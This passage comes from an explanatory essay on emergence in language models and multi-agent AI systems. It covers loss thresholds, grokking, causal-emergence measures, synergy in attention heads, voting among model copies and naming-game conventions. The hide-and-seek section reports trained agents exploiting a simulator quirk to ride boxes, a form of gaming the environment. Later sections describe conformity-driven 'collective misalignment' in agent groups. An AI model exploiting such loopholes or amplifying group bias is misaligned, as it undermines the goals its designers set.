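Better evidence comes from experiments that use continuous measures from the start. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. They compared the scores with each model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

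On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then they gradually improved. The exam questions showed the same threshold on a continuous measure, the probability that the models gave to the correct option. The curve bends at the threshold rather than jumping, much as a magnet's magnetisation grows from zero as the magnet cools below its critical temperature.

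Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, so loss is a better control parameter than size. It also works as a macrostate, because anyone who knows the loss can largely ignore the model's size and how much text it was trained on. But this holds only when the kind of training text stays the same. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and others in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities.

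Du and colleagues' results also cast doubt on one of Schaeffer's tests. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. In Du's experiment, the Brier score improved even before the threshold, but the models had not necessarily learned any answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives a probability of 1 to a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets a better score, 0.75, without having any more information about which option is correct.

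Chance differences between training runs can also make gradual progress look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which affects factors such as their starting weights. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The split remained under a continuous measure based on loss.

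As the networks grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually. Developers of large models usually train only one model of each size. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If they train one model at each size, the first two might fail and the next three succeed, which would look like a threshold at the third size. In another series, the threshold could appear at the second or fourth size. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. Highly successful runs first appeared suddenly, but at much smaller sizes than the one at which most runs succeeded.

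They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layers 80 times and training it further on news text mixed with exam questions. When 10% of the text was exam questions, some runs scored close to zero and the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The low-scoring runs had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the split reflects differences in learning how to answer more than differences in knowledge.

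Limited capacity can produce real thresholds. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Xinran Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies were too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. A similar threshold appeared as the model grew. According to Gu, training devotes a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the loss most, so rare facts get none until the gains elsewhere become small enough. The thresholds also appeared in the loss.

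Berti and colleagues also report a study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of public models on twelve tests and found no sharp jumps in ability. However, these models differ in design and training text, so their thresholds probably fall at different sizes. Averaging across the models would turn many sharp steps into a smooth curve.

The clearest thresholds are in toy tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. No metric can remove that limit, and the paper presents it as a very strong argument against the mirage claim. The limit shows that not every jump comes from scoring, but Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that every jump does. A toy task also cannot show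 what caused GPT-3's jumps.

### Sudden changes during training

A single network can also change abruptly without growing. In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on tables of arithmetic and logic with some entries missing. After about 1,000 steps, the networks had memorised the entries they had seen but failed on nearly all the others. Their accuracy on the missing entries rose only after about 100,000 steps, and was almost perfect by a million. The researchers called this delayed success "grokking".

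*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises a theory of grokking by Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel. In their account, memorising the examples and following the general rule correspond to two competing stable states of a simple two-layer network. When the balance between them shifts, the network can switch abruptly from one to the other, as water does when it boils.

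Hong and Hong's own experiment is less convincing. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare one character at a time, and report a transition at which it began to produce whole words. The loss showed no such transition. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so counting correct words can create a jump, just as counting fully correct sums can.

### A simpler description inside the network

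Krakauer and colleagues argue that the dispute over curves misses the point. In their view, a jump in test scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A fluid has a much simpler description than its molecules, whether or not anything about it changes abruptly. A computer program may do nothing useful until somebody adds the last line, but its sudden success is not emergence. They require a new, simpler description of the system's inner workings that predicts what it will do without reference to every weight. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

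- **Scaling:** adding components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work better.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to represent what it encounters.
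- **Generalisation:** what the system learns on one task helps it with different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of structure. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour, as molecules do in a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system draws its structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts every weight in a language model individually, using a vast amount of human writing. An ability may therefore reflect what the text already contained, and the researchers conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in such a system.

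The distinction does not rule out emergence in trained systems. The evolved automata that decide a majority are a good example, since their moving boundaries nearly follow a law of their own. The evidence for language models is less complete. One transformer, trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of compression, but note that another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and that there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose its moves.

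*Invariance before structure* tracked changes inside a small network as it learned to predict chaotic motion. Versions with different fixed settings began to form similar representations within the first few passes through the data. About 30 passes later, the representation became better at predicting its own future, relative to what the individual units could predict. The second change did not occur when the researchers scrambled the order of the training targets, so it depended on learning how the motion unfolds in time. Such results are more direct evidence about emergence than test scores are, though this network had only 500 fixed units and a small trained layer.

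### Emergence and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that language models are intelligent, but that doubt does not follow from their definition of emergence. They define intelligence as solving a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas that can be adapted from one problem to another. They compare language models to calculators, which exceed human ability without understanding anything, and say that a gifted mathematician is clearly more than a vast collection of calculators. In September 2025, they saw little reason to expect intelligence from models trained to do well on tests.

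By the end of 2026, this comparison had become hard to defend. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A calculator follows procedures people have already worked out, but the model could not have memorised this proof because no proof was known.

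The objection about efficiency remains. Krakauer and colleagues point to the models' extremely inefficient use of energy. The first version of the proof also had 17 million lines, although a version of 76,000 lines followed within a week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. Someone who defines intelligence as doing a great deal with very little effort can still deny that Claude has it. But that is a judgement about efficiency, and it no longer supports doubts about how original or difficult the models' work can be. The proof also does not settle the question of emergence, because it does not show whether Claude's network has a simpler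 internal description.

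## Testing whether a whole carries more than its parts

A simple description of a network could be useful to researchers even if what it describes has no effect on the network's behaviour. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into a general objection to emergence, called the exclusion argument. When one of the copying balls moves to the left box, we might explain the move by the large majority of balls there. But the ball followed three particular balls, and their positions were enough to cause the move. The majority therefore didn't cause it, unless the move had two complete causes.

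Kim was mainly concerned with minds. If the state of a brain's neurons is enough to cause the brain's next state, a thought that depends on those neurons seems to cause nothing. A whole also can't change its own future without changing its parts. An emergent property with powers of its own would therefore need downward causation, in which the whole acts on its parts, but the parts' effects on one another are already enough to cause what they do.

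Defenders of strong emergence reply that the parts are not sufficient, but they then need laws of a kind that Carroll and Parola found no reason in known physics to believe in. Others object that neurons consist of molecules, and molecules of smaller particles, so the same argument would leave causal power only at the lowest level of physics, and cells and hurricanes would cause nothing. This is a good reason to suspect a mistake in the argument, but it doesn't show where the mistake is.

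In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that the levels do not compete. In his example, physics fixes the behaviour of the particles in a nose, at least probabilistically, and the nose's owner scratches it because it itches. Both statements can be true of the same events. This view preserves everyday talk of causes, but only by giving up the idea that the higher level adds anything to physics.

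The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defends that idea with an argument about what counts as a cause. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The exact arrangement of the air molecules was sufficient for the reading but not necessary, because countless other arrangements would have produced it. The temperature was both sufficient and necessary, so Hoel considers it the better answer to what caused the reading.

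### Effective information

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi tried to measure this difference in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). Their measure, effective information, comes from an imagined experiment. An experimenter puts a system into each of its n states equally often and records the next state. Effective information is how many bits the choice of starting state reveals about the next state, on average:

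EI = (1/n) Σ p(next | start) log₂[p(next | start) / p(next)],

where the sum runs over all starting and next states, and p(next) is how often each next state occurs in the whole experiment.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes a family of systems whose effective information rises when some of their states are merged. In the version with four states, states 1, 2 and 3 move at random among themselves, and state 4 stays where it is. Over the whole experiment each next state occurs a quarter of the time. From state 1, 2 or 3, three next states have probability 1/3 instead of 1/4, which is worth log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. From state 4, one next state has probability 1 instead of 1/4, which is worth 2 bits. The average is

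(3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call the fourth state B, A always leads to A and B to B, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. With eight states, seven of which move at random among themselves, the detailed description has 0.54 bits, while the merged one still has 1. As the number of states grows, the effective information of the detailed description falls towards zero.

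However, the two figures come from experiments that weight the starting states differently, and this difference accounts for the gain. An experimenter who tries A and B equally often puts the system into state 4 half the time and into each of the other three states a sixth of the time. With these weights, starting in state 1 raises the probability of each of three next states from 1/6 to 1/3, and starting in state 4 raises the probability of one next state from 1/2 to 1. Each change is worth 1 bit, so the detailed description also has exactly 1 bit. Conversely, if the experimenter tries A three-quarters of the time, as the original weights imply, the merged description has only 0.81 bits.

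Aaronson made this criticism in 2017. Anyone who knows a system's detailed state can work out its merged state, so if the weights match, the detailed description always predicts at least as much.

Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replies that matching the weights makes no sense for real experiments. If we matched them when measuring how a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to count the arrangements of atoms that make up "up" and "down" and weight the two positions accordingly. Nobody tests a switch that way, so this is a fair point about experiments. But in making it, Hoel concedes that the two levels receive different tests, so a higher score at one level cannot show that the whole has causal power its parts lack. Under the best choice of weights, the four detailed states also carry 1 bit, and no way of merging them can carry more.

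Another criticism, made in *Causal Emergence* (2022), a paper from the California Institute of Technology, is that Hoel's averaging leads to ambiguous interventions on merged states. If state 3 jumped to state 4 half the time while states 1 and 2 never did, the effect of "putting the system into A" would depend on which of the three the experimenter used. Averaging over them gives a probability of 1/6, which is wrong for all three. The paper also objects that the equal weights are unrelated to the system under study.

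Hoel's 2026 version of the theory discards merged descriptions that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics. It also replaces the comparison of bits with a score equal to determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors. The score equals the effective information divided by log₂ n, the maximum for n states. In the four-state example, merging raises the score from 0.41 to 1. With matched weights the score still rises, from 0.5 to 1, so the gain no longer depends on changing the experiment.

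With matched weights, both descriptions carry 1 bit. The score doubles because that amount is divided by the maximum, which merging lowers from 2 bits to 1. The score therefore measures how little of a description is wasted, which is close to Shalizi's idea that emergent variables allow more efficient prediction. It can tell good summaries from bad ones. In a six-state example from *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025), merging suitable pairs of states raised the score from 0.63 to 0.84, while another grouping with the same number of states lowered it to 0.13.

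Hoel rejects the view that such summaries are merely convenient, and *Consilience in Causation* reports that more than a dozen other measures of causation show similar gains. Those measures all build on sufficiency and necessity, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent measures would be. Hoel's answer to Kim is also milder than before. The original theory implied that the best level excluded the others, but now each level contributes whatever it adds to the levels below it. Jansma and Hoel compared all 52 possible groupings of a five-state system and found that only five contributed anything. But a summary can gain in efficiency just by leaving out irrelevant detail, and Kim could accept that gain without accepting that the summary causes anything.

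### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Another approach compares the whole with its parts taken one at a time, instead of with the complete list of their states. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed dividing the information that several sources carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from several sources together.

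Two cases are clear. In the first, both sources are copies of the same random bit and the target is that bit. Either source gives the full 1 bit and the other adds nothing, so all the information is redundant. In the second, the sources are two independent random bits and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Either source alone leaves the target as uncertain as before, but both together determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic. Depth perception is an example of synergy, because the brain combines slightly different images from the two eyes to judge distance.

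For two sources the quantities obey three equations:

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + both unique parts + synergistic

There are four unknowns, so one of them needs a separate definition. A common choice, the minimum rule, sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). A rival called BROJA defines synergy as the information that can be removed by recombining the two sources while preserving how each one relates to the target. Synergistic disclosure measures how much someone could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source. The table gives the results for two random bits, which are independent except in the first row.

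| Target | Bits from either source alone | Bits from both | Synergy by the minimum rule | Synergy by BROJA | Synergy by disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, of which both sources are copies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND (1 only if both are 1) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| The two bits side by side | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, each source supplies a different half of the target, so it seems natural to call the information unique, as BROJA does. The minimum rule compares only amounts, so it treats the two different bits as the same one. Each definition satisfies some reasonable requirements, but none can satisfy them all, because some contradict one another. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) concludes that no definition is best for every purpose. The number of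 terms also grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources.

### A test for emergence

In 2020 Fernando Rosas and colleagues used this decomposition to define emergence. In their account, a summary V of a system is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no part carries alone. Checking this directly requires the full statistics of all the parts, so they also proposed a simpler test:

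Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part i now; V next).

If Ψ is positive, V predicts its own next value better than the parts do when we take them one at a time and add up the results.

Suppose that two lamps switch on and off at random, except that the number of lit lamps always stays odd or always stays even. If V is whether that number is odd or even, the present value of V determines the next one, but one lamp alone gives no information about it. Ψ is therefore 1 bit. This doesn't refute Kim, because the two lamps together determine V, so V carries no more information than both lamps combined.

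The same applies to downward causation. Pedro Mediano, Rosas and colleagues extended the decomposition to changes over time. One term in the extended version covers information that the parts first hold only jointly and that one part later holds by itself. For example, the first lamp might be on at the next step if exactly one of the two lamps is on now, and off otherwise. The researchers identify this term with downward causation, but it is a much weaker idea than the one Kim attacked, because the lamps and their rule account for everything that happens.

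Redundancy can make the test miss emergence. Suppose a magnet of 100 spins has a magnetisation of 0.95 and is equally likely to point up or down, and let V be its direction. The direction almost never changes, so V carries nearly 1 bit about its next value. Each spin agrees with the magnet's direction 97.5% of the time, so it carries 0.83 bits about that value. The sum over all the spins is 83 bits, which makes Ψ about −82. The sum is this large because the spins all carry much the same information and it is counted 100 times. This would mask any synergy elsewhere in the magnet.

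A negative Ψ is inconclusive. In the 500-unit network studied in *Invariance before structure*, Ψ stayed below zero throughout training, even after a correction for information shared by pairs of units, so the paper interprets only how Ψ rose and fell.

A positive result does not show that the parts interact, either. Suppose many people each toss two coins and leave them on a table. Let V be the number of heads each person gets. V carries 1.5 bits about its next value, because it does not change, while each coin alone carries 0.5 bits about that value. Ψ is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits, although neither coin affects the other. The synergy comes entirely from counting the heads, since one coin is more informative about the total when we also know the other. So the coins pass the test, while the magnet, whose order does come from interaction, fails it.

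Small samples cause further errors because the usual estimate of mutual information treats observed frequencies as true probabilities, so chance patterns look like information. With 50 observations of two unrelated binary variables, the estimate averages about 0.014 bits instead of zero. If each variable has four values, as a pair of binary parts does, it averages about 0.14 bits. The error is thus larger for combinations than for single parts, which can create the appearance of synergy.

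In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) took several precautions when applying these tests to groups of AI agents in a guessing game. Riedl sorted the agents' guesses into two categories, studied pairs instead of the whole group in one of the tests, and added half a count to every category so that none was empty. Riedl also compared the results with scrambled data, including data that shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another. This shift preserves each agent's behaviour but disrupts any coordination between them. The same kind of comparison would show that the coins' high score isn't evidence of coordination, because two unrelated coins score just as highly.

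### A synergistic core in language models

Rosner and colleagues' experiments left open whether a language model's attention heads carry information that exists only in their combination. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for such information, called synergy. They had models answer prompts in six categories, ranging from correcting grammar to imagining life underwater. For each of the 100 tokens in an answer, they recorded the strength of every head's output as a single number. For each pair of heads, they then measured how much of the information its current values gave about its next ones was redundant or synergistic, counting only information that stayed in the same form from one token to the next.

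Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic relations with other heads, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model for which the researchers measured experts instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training, the pattern was missing at the start and formed gradually. The model's design did not change, so training must have produced the pattern.

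Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to the human brain, where earlier research had found more redundancy in areas that handle sensation and movement and more synergy in areas that combine information. In both brains and models, the synergistic links also formed a network with short routes between its members, while the redundant links formed separate clusters.

To test whether the core matters, they switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The probabilities moved further than when they switched off heads in random order. In a second test, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and gave the models mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic heads and least when it affected the most redundant ones.

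Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics while allowing only half of its attention heads to change. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the more synergistic half gave better results than training the redundant half or a random half. When the model instead learned to imitate worked solutions, which half was trained made no significant difference. They suggest that reinforcement learning encourages general skills, which depend on synergy, while imitation encourages memorising, which any part of the network can do.

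These interventions are better evidence than a map of correlations, but they don't show that synergy itself makes the heads important. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, so damage to them might matter more because of what those layers do. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations. Other researchers had found that they could remove some middle layers with little loss. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the tests in that work may have been too easy to need the integration of information that the middle layers provide.

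The measurements are also narrow. The researchers reduced each head's output to a single number for its strength, which captures little of its content. They did not measure the layers between the attention heads, which contain much of the network and may store facts. They measured how much information a pair of heads carries about its own next activity, not about the right answer, so two heads could be highly synergistic in this sense without jointly carrying any information about the task.

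There is some doubt about which definition of redundancy the study used. Its methods section describes Williams and Beer's original measure, which takes a minimum separately for each value of the target. But Rosas, who co-wrote the study, reports in a paper with Riedl that it used the simpler minimum rule.

### Synergy as a standard for AI

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to stop using "emergence" and "synergy" as loose terms of praise for AI systems. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. Unlike the emergent abilities Wei and colleagues described, this kind of emergence would not require a jump in a test score. The same standard would apply to attention heads, groups of agents, and people working with AI.

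Their example of the last kind is a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann, which compared how well people answered questions alone and with an AI's help. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself. On the hardest questions, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 31–38% of the time, compared with 17–19% on the easiest. Riedl and Rosas reason that when neither the person nor the AI alone has much information about the answer, there is little unique or redundant information to explain the improvement, so most of it must come from synergy. They also count it as emergence when the AI merely prompts people to recall something they already knew.

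The proposal also leads to testable predictions. For grokking, Riedl and Rosas predict that redundancy will dominate while a network memorises its examples, and that synergy will abruptly replace it when the network begins to generalise. A gradual change would be evidence against this prediction.

Some critics object that simpler measures would do. Riedl and Rosas reply that researchers should keep using those measures, but correctly point out that plain mutual information cannot distinguish a copied bit from an exclusive-or, since the sources jointly carry 1 bit about the target in both cases. They give a similar answer to people who prefer O-information, a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy. It is easier to calculate for large systems, but interpreting it still requires distinguishing the two. Other frameworks describe which parts are connected or identify useful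 large-scale variables. Because these frameworks do not classify the information involved, Riedl and Rosas see them as complements.

Critics might also say that attention heads, groups of agents and human–AI teams have too little in common for one theory. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ and leave it to experiments to show whether findings about one apply to the others. They also acknowledge that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and how far ahead, or how to define redundancy. They therefore ask researchers to report these choices, try alternatives, and check their software on simple cases with known answers, such as the copied bit and exclusive-or.

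These rules would make claims about synergy easier to compare, but synergy is a doubtful standard for emergence itself. A magnet is remarkable because its spins agree, and this agreement appears mainly as redundancy. The two coins, however, have synergy under any definition that allows no negative amounts. Riedl and Rosas state their standard as a necessary condition, which the coins do not contradict, but in the human–AI example they treat a positive amount of synergy as sufficient for emergence. Elsewhere they warn that synergy in a system's behaviour does not prove that its parts interact in an equally complex way. To support causal claims, they recommend changing something at random, such as which heads are switched off or what instructions the agents receive, and measuring the effect on synergy and performance.

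## Coordination among trained agents

A group of agents can do better than its members even if none of them influences another. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so a majority vote is right 78% of the time. This gain comes from aggregation, like the gain from a higher quorum when scout bees choose independently. A group that outperforms its members therefore doesn't show that they coordinate, and the fair comparison is with a majority vote of members answering independently.

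Votes among AI agents usually gain less than this, because developers often build a group from copies of one model, and the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two copies being right on the same question, N copies are worth about

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent voters. With ρ = 0.6, 16 copies are worth only 1.6 independent voters, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.7.

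### Cognitive cells

*Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes studying groups of language models the way researchers study cellular automata. The component stays fixed, and the experimenter changes only the number of components, their connections and the messages they can send. Each component, or "cognitive cell", is a small language model with fixed weights, a limited memory and a set message format. Anything useful that a pattern in the Game of Life does must come from interaction, because a single cell can do nothing useful alone. Researchers can't assume this of cognitive cells, which can already solve problems alone, so they have to show that interaction added something.

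Ferreira used two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and gave each the same problems many times to measure ρ. At a moderate setting for randomness, the smaller model got 37% of the arithmetic problems right, with ρ = 0.58. The larger one got 43% right, but its ρ was 0.92, so a more accurate model can be less suited to voting. More randomness made the smaller model's copies less alike, so accuracy kept improving up to a larger number of voters. At the highest setting, a single copy was right 47% of the time, but the vote was right 63% of the time. The wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, so the right one could win with less than half of the votes.

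The next test compared a vote among 16 copies with three kinds of interaction: a debate, a shared blackboard, and a chain in which each copy revises the previous answer. All four methods used about the same amount of computing. On 60 arithmetic problems, the vote was right 52% of the time and each kind of interaction 50%. Interaction therefore had no clear advantage over the vote in this setting. The test could have missed a modest benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from interaction being 10 percentage points worse than the vote to 7 points better.

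Ferreira spread the facts needed for an answer over documents too long for any one cell's memory. Neither a single cell nor a vote among cells can solve such a task, so any success must come from the messages they exchange. Ferreira calls this kind of success "strong emergence", but it would be weak emergence in the usual sense, because it would follow from the cells and their messages. The smaller cell could not reliably pass on more than about three facts at once, and it failed tasks that needed more. The larger one could pass on ten, but it still did not solve the tasks reliably, because its running answer drifted as messages accumulated.

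### Hide-and-seek

Agents that learn while they compete can influence one another much more strongly, because each agent's improvement changes the problem its opponents have to solve. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

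The playing area contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and agents could lock objects in place. Apart from a penalty for leaving the playing area, the score depended only on who was visible, so it gave no direct reward for using a box or a ramp. New strategies nevertheless appeared one after another:

| Games played in training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase hiders, who run away |
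| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, but the seekers then learned to ride boxes. They could do this because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. Artificial evolution turned up similar simulator peculiarities when it was used to design robot controllers.

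The order of the strategies is good evidence that competition produced them. Seekers have little use for a ramp until hiders build walls, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers use them. Fewer stages appeared, however, when Baker and colleagues varied the surroundings less from game to game during training.

The evidence for cooperation within teams is weaker. When building a shelter, hiders often each fetched a different box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues see this as division of labour. But two hiders who ignored each other could also lock more boxes than one, so the totals alone do not show that the hiders coordinated.

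### Agreeing on a name

The hide-and-seek agents' weights changed as they learned. When language models talk to one another, their weights usually stay fixed, and they influence each other through the text they add to each other's prompts. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether this influence is enough to establish a convention.

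They used the naming game, which Baronchelli and other colleagues had already tried with human volunteers. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each agent chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt lists its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points. It does not mention a larger group, and agents earn no points for agreement beyond the pair.

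Groups of agents built from each of four language models settled on a single letter. Groups using three of the models agreed within 15 rounds, while those using the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups with all 26 letters to choose from. Different runs ended with different letters, which is a case of broken symmetry. But some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first choice.

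The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 by limiting agents to two letters, Q and M. With no history, an agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. After one meeting, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not. An imbalance appeared after two meetings. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over the most likely histories, the third choice was M 56% of the time. Agents then met M more often, which made them more likely to choose it again.

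Single agents therefore have some of the bias, which appears when they are tested with the right two meetings in memory but not when their memory is empty. Interaction produces those histories and then amplifies the small imbalance until the whole group uses one letter.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions. They started with every agent using the same letter, then introduced committed agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. For most of the models, the researchers counted only conversions within 30 rounds, so a smaller share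 might have succeeded with more time.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game and its expected outcome, agreement, from their training text. They also considered agreement trivial because agents repeat a letter that has worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, reports that every model they asked answered that the game had only two players. A player who believes this should stick with the first letter that works. If all the agents had done so, different pairs would have got stuck on different letters.

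The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour. Training may well have taught the models to keep what works and change what does not, but this local rule alone does not determine which letter wins. Agreement can also have a simple explanation and still be emergent. The copying balls follow an even simpler rule, and they too end up nearly all in one box.

### Luck and group size

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) shows that agents can reach agreement by luck as well as by reasoning. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability of using each possible name. A randomly chosen speaker draws a name from its probabilities, and a randomly chosen listener then becomes more likely to use that name.

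Suppose all the agents are undecided between "dog" and "cat", and one speaker happens to say "dog". If the listener moves its probability of saying "dog" a fifth of the way towards 1, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The group's average rises to 0.5125 if there are 8 agents, but only to 0.500125 if there are 800. The listener is now more likely to say "dog" to another agent, so the chance preference can spread. If speakers could pass on their exact probabilities instead of a single name, undecided agents would stay undecided forever.

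In a small group, such accidents can determine the choice before a slight preference shared by all the agents has much effect, but in a large group they mostly cancel out and the preference prevails. Tanaka found this difference in experiments with GPT-4o, where groups of 8 chose different names in different runs, while groups of 800 consistently chose "cat". Tanaka's model thus provides a second baseline in addition to a vote, which shows what agents can achieve without interacting. The model shows how agents can interact and agree without learning anything about the question.

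Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how group size affects the naming game, using four models and eleven pairs of words. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to draw the agents' choices. The group size above which the same word always won ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

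Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. A single agent's first choice is therefore a poor predictor of what a group will do.

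### Conformity as magnetism

Agents in the naming game learn about the group only through their own meetings. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, instead told each agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. They did this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. For almost every combination, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the formula

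P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where m is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The number β measures how strongly an agent conforms, and h measures its own preference.

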